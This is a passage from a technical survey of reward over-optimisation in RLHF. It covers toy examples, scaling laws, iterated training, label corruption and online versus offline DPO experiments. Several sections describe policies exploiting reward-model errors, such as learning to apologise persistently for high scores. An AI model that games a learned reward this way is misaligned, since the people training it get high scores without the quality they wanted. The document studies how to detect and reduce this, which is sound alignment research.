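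Such a mistake is easy to make. In 1,000 labelled pairs from π_ref, only about two compare C with another response, which leaves a standard error of about 1.5 in its reward. With β = 0.1 and ηβ = 0.05, exact natural-gradient steps have this effect:

| Steps | Probability of C | KL from π_ref | Learned objective Ĵ | True objective J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
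| 6 | 2.6% | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 9.8% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 55% | 3.4 | 1.21 | 0.11 |
| Limit | 98% | 6.7 | 1.31 | −0.64 |

The learned objective rises throughout, while the true objective peaks at step 6. Early steps mostly move probability from A to B, which improves the true objective. Later steps move it from B to C. Between steps 6 and 10, the optimisation error falls by 0.08 but the reward error rises by 0.14. From step 16 on, the policy is worse than the untrained one.

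*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* bounds the difference between Ĵ and J by the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, multiplied by a coverage factor that grows as the policy leaves that distribution. Here the root-mean-square error is only 0.063, but the coverage factor rises from 1.5 at step 6 to 31 in the limit. The bound therefore rises from 0.10 to 1.96, which is also the actual difference in the limit.

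*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy came to apologise persistently, and training collapsed.

A stronger KL penalty would prevent the damage in the three-response example. Early stopping is equivalent to a heavier penalty, so training to completion with β = 0.38 gives the same policy as stopping at step 6. But a stronger penalty would also hold back a rare response whose high score was correct. Developers often clip the log-ratios in the penalty to reduce noise, which weakens the penalty on rare responses. With the ratios clipped at 5, the penalty on the final policy in the table is too small by 0.18. Sampling more prompts or rollouts does not remove this bias.

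Pessimism is more selective. Subtracting one standard error from C's learned reward reduces it to 0.5, below B's, and the trained policy then almost never produces C. Chi-squared preference optimization has a similar effect because it penalizes rare responses more heavily. But a pessimistic method would also reject C if C's true reward were 2.

A developer can also stop training when a separate measure of quality stops improving. *Critical-State RL* (2026) gives a toy problem where the true score peaks at 0.565 at step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60, while the learned score keeps rising. Stopping based on a noisy measurement of the true score ended training after 9 steps on average, with a true score of 0.560. Waiting for the learned score to level off took 19 steps and still gave a true score of 0.547. Crude early stopping works well in this example partly because the harm is assumed to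 build up gradually.

*EvalStop* (2026) automates the decision to stop training, using held-out evaluation scores. In simulation, 98% of the runs it flagged were over-optimising, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of healthy runs. The method has not yet been validated on real training traces.

Held-out scores can also reveal errors not caused by a shortage of labels. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model learned to answer questions by searching, with a handwritten reward for searches, citations and format as well as correct answers. Between steps 500 and 1,000, its training score rose while its held-out accuracy fell from about 27% to 20%.

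### Measured curves of over-optimisation

Researchers call this rise and fall reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human annotators would have been too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the true scores and label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each one. They used PPO and, separately, best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned score.

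If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the true score closely followed

- d(a − b log d) for PPO
- d(a − bd) for best-of-n

with a and b fitted separately for each method. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller b and nearly the same a, so the peak came later and was higher. In these runs, which had no KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps. So d was roughly proportional to t, and the PPO curve approximates how the true score changes with policy steps.

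When Gao and colleagues (2022) added a KL penalty, the true score levelled off earlier but was no higher at any given divergence. They compare the effect to early stopping and warn that it may depend on the training settings. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped, but training on the same labels four times did not.

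Gao and colleagues (2022) attribute most of the fall in true reward to responses unlike those in the training data, as in the three-response example. Random noise in the reward model can't by itself explain the fall. If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent normal noise with the same variance as the true reward, selecting for a high learned reward still raises the true reward, on average by half as much as the learned reward.

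Offline methods over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the PPO formula to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of true scores. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

The 2022 experiments found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of different responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. If n comparisons are available and the policy's KL divergence from π_ref is at most D, its gain in true reward is at most

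σ√(2 · the smaller of D and log(1 + 2pn)),

where p is the fraction of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The second limit arises because n comparisons involve at most 2n responses, of which about 2pn are relevant to the prompt. The labels contain no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pn.

This suggests stopping updates once the divergence D reaches about log(pn). With p = 0.01, the second limit allows a divergence of about 5.3 for 10,000 comparisons and 9.9 for a million, but the largest possible gain rises only from 3.3σ to 4.5σ. A developer wouldn't know p, but whatever its value, ten times as many comparisons allow only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

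Aouad and colleagues tested the formula for n from 600 to 300,000, using a 70-billion-parameter model to provide the true scores and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, √(log n) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true score, log n explained 99.0%, and √n explained 80.3%. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so the experiments do not test policy steps directly.

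The theory also explains when extra optimisation is useless but not harmful. The proof uses a reward model that gives each response its average true reward given the labels. Any policy's expected true reward then equals its expected learned reward, so further optimisation can't lower either. True reward can fall only if the reward model systematically overestimates the rewards of the responses that optimisation favours.

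### Fresh labels

A policy that exploits a reward model also produces the responses needed to correct that model. In the three-response example, 1,000 pairs from the policy at step 6 would include about 50 comparisons involving C instead of two, nearly all of them against B. The reward model predicts that C will beat B 73% of the time, but the true figure is 27%, so 50 labels would expose the mistake.

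Gao and colleagues (2022) used their PPO curve to predict the benefit of repeated rounds. If K rounds each cover a distance of d/K, and a and b stay the same, the final true score is

K · (d/K)(a − b log(d/K)) = d(a − b log d) + b d log K.

The gain from retraining is bd log K after K rounds, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The second round adds 0.69bd, the third 0.41bd and the fourth 0.29bd.

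*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tests repeated rounds directly. Each of its four rounds collected new labels for 1,000 instructions, retrained a small reward model and ran 6,000 PPO steps on a 410-million-parameter policy. Over-optimisation shrank with each round but remained after the fourth. For most variants, true reward improved more slowly after three rounds. This fits the predicted pattern, although the reward models improved between rounds, which the formula does not account for.

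Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far helped most. Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most robust choice, though it limited how far the policy could move. Runs that continued from an earlier policy often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes updating the reward model during policy training and giving it the policy's internal activations as an additional input. This makes it harder for the policy to exploit a fixed pattern such as apologising.

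### Update rules that aim at the wrong policy

Some methods can do harm even with a perfect reward model. Suppose each round maximises reward minus a KL penalty for leaving the previous policy π_k, instead of π_ref. The closed form then gives π_{k+1} ∝ π_k exp(r/β), and after K rounds

π_K ∝ π_ref exp(K r/β).

Replacing the reference policy with the fully trained policy after each of K passes gives the best policy for a KL strength of β/K. As K grows, the penalty approaches zero, and the policy concentrates on the response with the highest reward. *DeepSeekMath*'s outer loop also replaces the reference policy, so it would have this effect if every pass trained to completion.

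Take two responses that are equally likely under π_ref, with rewards that differ by 1 and β = 1.

| Rounds | Probability of the better response | Suboptimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 73% | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.28 |

The policy reaches the optimum in the first round, but by the third it is worse than the untrained policy. More accurate rewards would not prevent this. Whether it counts as harm depends on the objective. Average reward rises in every round, and REBEL's guarantee covers only reward, but Kim and colleagues object that the policy no longer matches π*.

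Collapse also makes reward errors more damaging. In the three-response example with β = 1, the average true reward rises from 0.73 to 0.87 and then 0.92 over the first three rounds, but falls to 0.89 in the fourth and 0.77 in the fifth.

One remedy is to use the original π_ref as the reference in every round. Another is to keep π_k as the reference but subtract β_c log(π_k/π_ref) from the reward, where β_c is a chosen constant. Each round then multiplies the old log-ratio by 1 − β_c/β before adding r/β, so for β_c below β the log-ratio settles at r/β_c instead of growing forever. Natural-gradient steps with a KL penalty follow the same recursion.

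Kim and colleagues compared REBEL with this recalibrated version on general chat, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They measured win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length. The starting model scored 31.97%.

| Round | REBEL | Recalibrated version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.84% | 39.02% |
| 2 | 43.02% | 42.16% |
| 3 | 43.81% | 42.67% |
| 4 | 43.63% | 43.90% |
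| 5 | 42.90% | 44.07% |

REBEL peaked in round 3, while the recalibrated version improved in every round. REBEL's decline after round 3 was less than one point, and the results have no error bars.

Compounding probably doesn't fully explain the fall. REBEL's β was 10⁻⁶ in round 1, 10⁻⁴ in round 2 and 0.01 from round 3 on. If every fit had been exact, nearly all the tilt would have come from round 1, and rounds 4 and 5 together would have added 0.02% to it. The fits were presumably far from exact, so the policy may still have been moving towards an extreme target. Errors in the reward model could also have caused the fall.

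### Errors that remain however many labels arrive

Collecting new labels in every round can't correct a reward model that is unable to represent the true reward. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study this case for an optimistic learner that receives noisy scores. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best reward function in the learner's class. They prove that the average gap over K rounds is at most order

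d log(NK/δ)/(βK) + ζ²/β,

where d is the eluder dimension and N the number of candidate reward functions. The first term shrinks as K grows, and the second persists. It has the form derived earlier for small reward errors.

With β = 0.1 and ζ = 0.05, the persistent term, ζ²/β, is 0.025. For d = 10, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the first term falls to 0.025 after about 85,000 rounds, and further rounds could then at most halve the bound. Nika and colleagues' corresponding term is proportional to the error ζ, so ignoring constants, ζ²/β is smaller only when ζ is below β.

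The bound is fragile because ζ covers every response, including those the policy never produces. An error of 0.5 on one strange response makes the persistent term 2.5, although rewards lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm also needs ζ as an input, or has to try several values. Hong and colleagues leave preference labels and heavy-tailed reward errors to future work. A KL penalty alone may not be enough for heavy-tailed errors.

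Faulty labels can have the same lasting effect. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, add an unknown shift ξ_i to the reward difference behind each label i. A shift of 2 between equally good responses changes the first one's chance of winning from 50% to 88%. Let S be the sum of the absolute shifts over all K rounds, with one label per round. For rewards between 0 and R, the expected gap of a policy picked at random from the rounds is at most order

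(3 + e^R) · log K · √(C_cov (log(KN/δ) + S)/K),

where C_cov is the coverability coefficient from XPO's bound.

If S stays fixed or grows only logarithmically, the gap still shrinks at roughly the usual 1/√K. If a constant share of labels is corrupt, S grows in proportion to K, and the bound never reaches zero. Suppose 1% of labels have a shift of 2, with R = 1 and C_cov = 2. Even with the omitted constant and log K both set to 1, the part of the bound that doesn't shrink is about 1.1, which is more than the whole range of the rewards. To reduce it to 0.1, no more than about one label in 13,000 could be corrupt. The offline bound contains S/n in the same way, so online collection offers no special protection.

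To reduce the damage, Chen and colleagues estimate a corrective shift for each label and penalise its size with a weight λ. This caps the influence of labels that strongly contradict the current reward estimate. When λ = 0.7, the cap is 70% of the usual maximum. However, their theorems require λ to be at least σ(R). With λ that large, every estimated shift is zero, because two rewards between 0 and R can't differ by enough to trigger the correction. The guarantee therefore covers only training without the correction, and the correction has not been proved to improve the bound.

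Consistent bias is worse than occasional mistakes. If annotators always favour longer answers, every round contains the same bias, and more labels only help the reward model learn it more precisely. Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty for length during policy training, but developers can do this only for biases they already know about.

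## What experiments show about the number of updates

Kim and colleagues tested their theory with two on-policy DPO experiments. Both varied the number of label rounds and used labels from a reward model instead of people.

### Rounds of on-policy DPO

The first experiment used TL;DR and a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy. In each of the on-policy run's five rounds, the policy wrote two summaries of every post, a larger reward model labelled them, and DPO trained the policy on the new pairs. The offline run made five passes over the first round's pairs, so both runs started from the same data and took about the same number of gradient steps. GPT-5 mini compared each run's summaries with the starting model's. On average over five repeats, on-policy DPO finished well ahead, while offline DPO levelled off early and got worse after its first pass.

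The second experiment used the same general-chat task, starting model and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark as Kim and colleagues' test of REBEL. The table shows win rates as percentages. The starting model had a win rate of 31.97% with the adjustment for response length and 31.37% without it.

| Method and measure | Offline, 3 passes | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, adjusted for length | 41.26 | 39.83 | 43.16 | 45.44 |
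| DPO, not adjusted | 41.18 | 37.64 | 40.99 | 43.54 |
| Preference distillation, adjusted for length | 36.45 | 37.89 | 41.38 | 43.99 |

With the length adjustment, on-policy DPO was behind offline DPO after one round and ahead from the second. Without the adjustment, it didn't move ahead until the third round. Preference distillation replaces each binary label with the reward model's predicted probability. Its on-policy version was ahead of its offline version from the first round, but that offline version was also much weaker than offline DPO.

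After three rounds, the on-policy run had used three times as many labels as after one. If the offline data again came from the first round, two more passes over the old pairs added about 1.4 points, while two rounds of new pairs added 5.6. Some of that difference could come from having more labels, regardless of which policy generated the responses. The experiment did not include an offline run with three times as many pairs from the starting model, which would have separated the effect of more labels from the effect of using responses from updated policies.

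### Earlier evidence for an online advantage

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) kept the preference labels the same and varied the age of the responses. An 11-billion-parameter preference model defined the true preferences and relabelled four public datasets. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on those labels. The online method used the labels to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled new responses from the current policy at every step. Both methods had K = 1 and minimised the same loss, which is similar to DPO's.

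At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally had higher win rates than the offline ones, and their peak win rate was higher on every dataset. This was the case even though Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates and penalties offline, with up to 20,000 gradient steps, but used a single setting and 4,000 steps online.

They then tested five possible explanations:

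- **Coverage.** They saved all the pairs from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. In the original order, this reproduces the online run. In random order, the same pairs gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena, a dataset of side-by-side chatbot comparisons.
- **Poor responses in the data.** Offline training on pairs written by the finished online policy raised the win rate only slightly above the starting model's.
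- **Weak classification.** Offline policies correctly classified 60–70% of the dataset's pairs, while online policies classified fewer than half correctly but wrote better responses.
- **The loss function.** Simply imitating the preferred response in each pair left a gap on most datasets.
- **Model size.** Policies of up to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap slowly.

The second result seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' analysis, in which pairs from a policy close to π* are the most informative, so offline training on them should work very well. But that analysis assumes a small set of fixed features and an exact minimiser, so that labels on good responses determine the whole policy. A neural network, however, can reduce the loss by changing the relative probabilities of responses it almost never produces. Tang and colleagues suggest a similar cause, namely that the theory behind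 offline methods assumes the data cover every possible response. In their tests, offline data worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model, as in the first steps of an online run.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) attribute DPO's weakness to a mismatch between the dataset's responses and the model's own. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a safety dataset and measured the share of its responses that were safe. DPO reached 55.4% when it started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, and 71.8% when they first fine-tuned that model on the dataset's safe responses. Removing pairs in which both responses had the same safety label raised this to 95.8%. PPO reached over 99% from either starting model.

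Xu and colleagues also ran four rounds of iterative DPO, which scored 86.7%, 99.7%, 99.9% and 99.9%. Iterative DPO scored below the best offline run after the first round and above it from the second round on. A learned reward model labelled the responses, so the rounds used new responses but no new human judgements. On helpfulness, the same offline run scored −2.86, slightly better than iterative DPO in every round (−3.27 to −2.96).

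DPO performed poorly on programming problems even with fresh responses and almost perfect labels from test cases. On CodeContest, a set of competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the test problems before preference training. Iterative DPO lowered this to 3.2% and offline DPO to zero, while PPO raised it to 22.4%.

### How often the sampling model needs refreshing

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO and varied the number of gradient steps between refreshes of the sampling model. A fixed reward model chose the best and worst responses to each chat prompt, and a program checked the answers to mathematics problems. The experiment therefore varied the age of the sampled responses without collecting new human labels.

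| Steps between refreshes | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Never refreshed (offline) | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| 100 | 58.9 | unstable | unstable |
| 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| 5 | not tested | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| 1 (fully online) | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

On mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing at every step. On chat, intervals of 5 and 10 were far better than offline training, but whether they match fully online training depends on the benchmark. Scores at intervals of 10 and 1 differ by 1.5 points on AlpacaEval, which is within the noise, and by 7.4 points on Arena-Hard, which exceeds the noise. Lanchantin and colleagues call the semi-online and online results similar, but the Arena-Hard scores suggest that a ten-step delay can still reduce performance on chat.

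Even the less frequent schedules involve many refreshes. The chat runs lasted up to 1,500 steps, so an interval of 10 allows up to 150 refreshes. The dataset had only 1,000 prompts, so 32 steps made a full pass through it.

The natural-gradient recursion helps explain why the safe interval between refreshes varies. Measured in log-probabilities, a policy that is s steps old is 1/(1 − ηβ)^s times as far from π̂ as the current policy. At ηβ = 0.001, a policy 100 steps old is only 11% further away, while at ηβ = 0.2, a policy five steps old is three times as far away. How far the policy moves between refreshes therefore matters more than the number of steps.

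Tang and colleagues found the same tolerance when they shuffled the saved online data. Performance held up when they shuffled it only slightly, so that each pair stayed near its original place in the sequence, and fell substantially only with heavier shuffling.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) goes much further, using a variant of GRPO, the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*. Its runs include 4,096 policy updates but generate responses in only four stages, so the last update in each stage uses responses from a policy 1,023 updates old. To correct for the delay, the training code stores each response's probability under the policy that generated it.

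### Labels saved by collecting them online

To measure how many labels online collection saves, an experiment has to give the offline method the same number. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, did this with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and up to 200,000 labels. They compared four schedules:

- Offline RLHF collects all the labels on responses from the starting model.
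- Periodic RLHF collects 25,600 labels, retrains the reward model and policy from their starting points on all the data so far, and repeats.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every 64 labels.
- The exploring version of online RLHF also chooses, from 16 responses to each prompt, the pair whose outcome an ensemble of reward models is least sure about.

The first three schedules use 1, about 8 and about 3,100 rounds of labels. Periodic and online RLHF both did much better than offline RLHF, and the exploring version did best. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 labels. After that few labels, periodic RLHF would still have been in its first round, and its data would have been no different from the offline method's.

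The tenfold saving thus combines frequent updates with active exploration. It also depends on a change to the update rule. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to every training signal, which slightly raises the probability of all the responses used in training. Without this constant, online RLHF improved for a while and then collapsed. They also tried updating the policy without a reward model, which did only modestly better than offline RLHF.

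Their projected 1,000-fold saving at a million labels is much less certain, because it extrapolates the offline curve from 200,000 labels to a billion. The two fitted curves have different exponents, so the projected saving grows without limit as the number of labels increases. But in Kim and colleagues' theory, the saving on a fixed problem eventually levels off, up to logarithmic factors, at a constant that depends on coverage.

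In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) tried to reduce the number of true labels that online methods need. Their algorithm also trains an ensemble of reward models. In each round, it requests true labels only for prompts on which the ensemble disagrees about the best response, and it uses the ensemble's predictions as labels for the rest. With budgets of up to 30,000 true labels, it had higher win rates than online DPO on two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a smaller lead over an earlier exploration method. The experiment varied which prompts received true labels, but the policy also trained on predicted labels, so it got more training per true label. There was no offline baseline, so the saving is relative to other online methods. All the methods took their true labels from a reward model.

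### Narrowing the gap offline

If the online advantage comes partly from having a separate preference model, an offline method could use one too. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, fit a preference model to the offline labels and then train the policy on a mixture of the labels and the model's predictions. Standard DPO treats the preferred response as certain to win. Their method replaces that certainty with the target probability

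α + (1 − α)p̂,

where p̂ is the preference model's estimate and α is between 0 and 1. If p̂ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the target is 0.8. A close comparison therefore has less influence than it would under DPO. The method generates no new responses.

In a controlled test, a 7-billion-parameter reward model defined the true preferences, and all the methods trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Iterative DPO took its labels from a preference model fitted to the same offline data, so its three rounds generated new responses but added no labels from the 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the dataset's preferred responses. The lower rows show the results when some of the labels were randomly reversed.

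| Labels reversed | Offline DPO | Offline with distillation | Iterative, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.26 | 67.95 | 41.24 | 61.84 | 72.69 |
| 30% | 49.13 | 59.60 | 40.85 | 44.15 | 54.40 |
| 45% | 37.62 | 39.89 | 19.34 | 12.80 | 11.33 |

With clean labels, iterative DPO overtook both offline methods in round three. It may have started slowly partly because each round typically uses only a third of the prompts. Distillation finished nearly five points behind iterative DPO, with most of that gap coming from the comparison with the dataset's preferred responses, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable. Distillation closed about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. It took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 0.92 for offline DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO.

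Three rounds of iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, but not distillation, when 30% of labels were reversed. With 45% reversed, each round made the policy worse. Reversing 45% of labels cuts the signal in each label to a tenth, so a close comparison needs about 100 times as many labels for the same precision. The preference model was then so unreliable that training on fresh responses mainly exposed the policy to more of the preference model's errors.

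Zhang and colleagues also found that the separate preference model was better than DPO's implicit reward at picking the best and worst of up to 16 responses. When they distilled from an implicit reward instead, the policy had a lower win rate. Similarly, Shi and colleagues found that a separate reward model predicts preferences better when labels are scarce. These findings are harder to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' result that better classification did not lead to better responses, although Tang and colleagues tested the accuracy of the policy, not of a separate model acting as teacher.

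The benefit of soft labels also depends on the setting. In Kim and colleagues' chat experiment, offline preference distillation scored nearly five points below offline DPO. They multiplied reward differences by 100 before converting them to probabilities, which can make soft labels almost as extreme as binary ones.

When Tang and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with imitation of the preferred response, the offline policies matched the online ones on Chat Arena without a preference model, and did slightly better at high KL divergence. With this loss, offline training on shuffled online data also matched online training, so coverage does seem to explain the gap in that case.

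### How well the results fit the theory

Iterative DPO usually overtook offline DPO in the second or third round, if at all. This timing and the shrinking gains both fit Kim and colleagues' prediction that most of the benefit comes early. In their chat experiment, the length-adjusted score rose by 7.9 points, then 3.3, then 2.3. In Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, an automated harm score fell by 3.6 in the second round, 1.4 in the third and 0.9 in the fourth.

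If convergence were exponential, each gain would be the same fraction of the previous one. The fractions are instead 0.42 and then 0.68 in the first experiment, and 0.38 and then 0.62 in the second. In both, the third gain is larger than an exponential fitted to the first two would predict. But a win rate or harm score may not be proportional to the error that the theorem bounds, and three gains are too few to identify a rate.

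The theory also predicts that noisy gradient estimates can make policy steps worse. Xu and colleagues saw this with PPO on APPS, a second set of programming problems. Before preference training, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems. PPO with a batch size of 64 reduced this to 18.0%. Standardising the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, and a larger batch raised it to 42.3%. The number of policy steps would not explain these differences.

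None of these experiments reports the coverage constants that determine the theoretical thresholds. Zhang and colleagues' iterative method might have overtaken later than Kim and colleagues' because its batches were smaller, its labels came from a weaker model, or its starting policy had worse coverage. The published scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Measuring the suboptimality gap is harder still, even when a reward model defines the true reward, because it requires Z(x), the average of exp(r*/β) over responses from π_ref. If rewards under π_ref are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and β = 0.1, this average depends mostly on responses about ten standard deviations above the mean, which occur less than once in 10²³ samples. Tang and colleagues instead measure win rates against a policy trained online with the true preference model, but this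 policy is not guaranteed to be optimal.

Several of the methods also have a target other than π*. Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO replaces its reference policy after every round, and Asghari and colleagues penalise distance from a moving average of recent policies. In mathematics experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues found that responses were more likely to collapse to very short ones with a fixed reference. Kim and colleagues' theorem requires a fixed reference, so stable training may conflict with the conditions for its guarantee.

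Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval use a language model's preferences to judge responses, and these may differ from people's. Simulated preferences remove that uncertainty, but Asghari and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both generate them from the Bradley-Terry model, so their labels satisfy one of the theory's main assumptions by construction.

These experiments compare methods with unequal budgets, so it is hard to derive a general number of updates from their results. Kim and colleagues roughly match gradient steps but not labels. Asghari and colleagues match labels, but their online methods take more computing time because they generate 16 responses for every prompt they use. Zhang and colleagues match the true labels, but iterative DPO takes nearly three times as long to train as offline DPO. The number of rounds in any one of these experiments applies only to a developer with a similar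 balance of labeling and computing costs.
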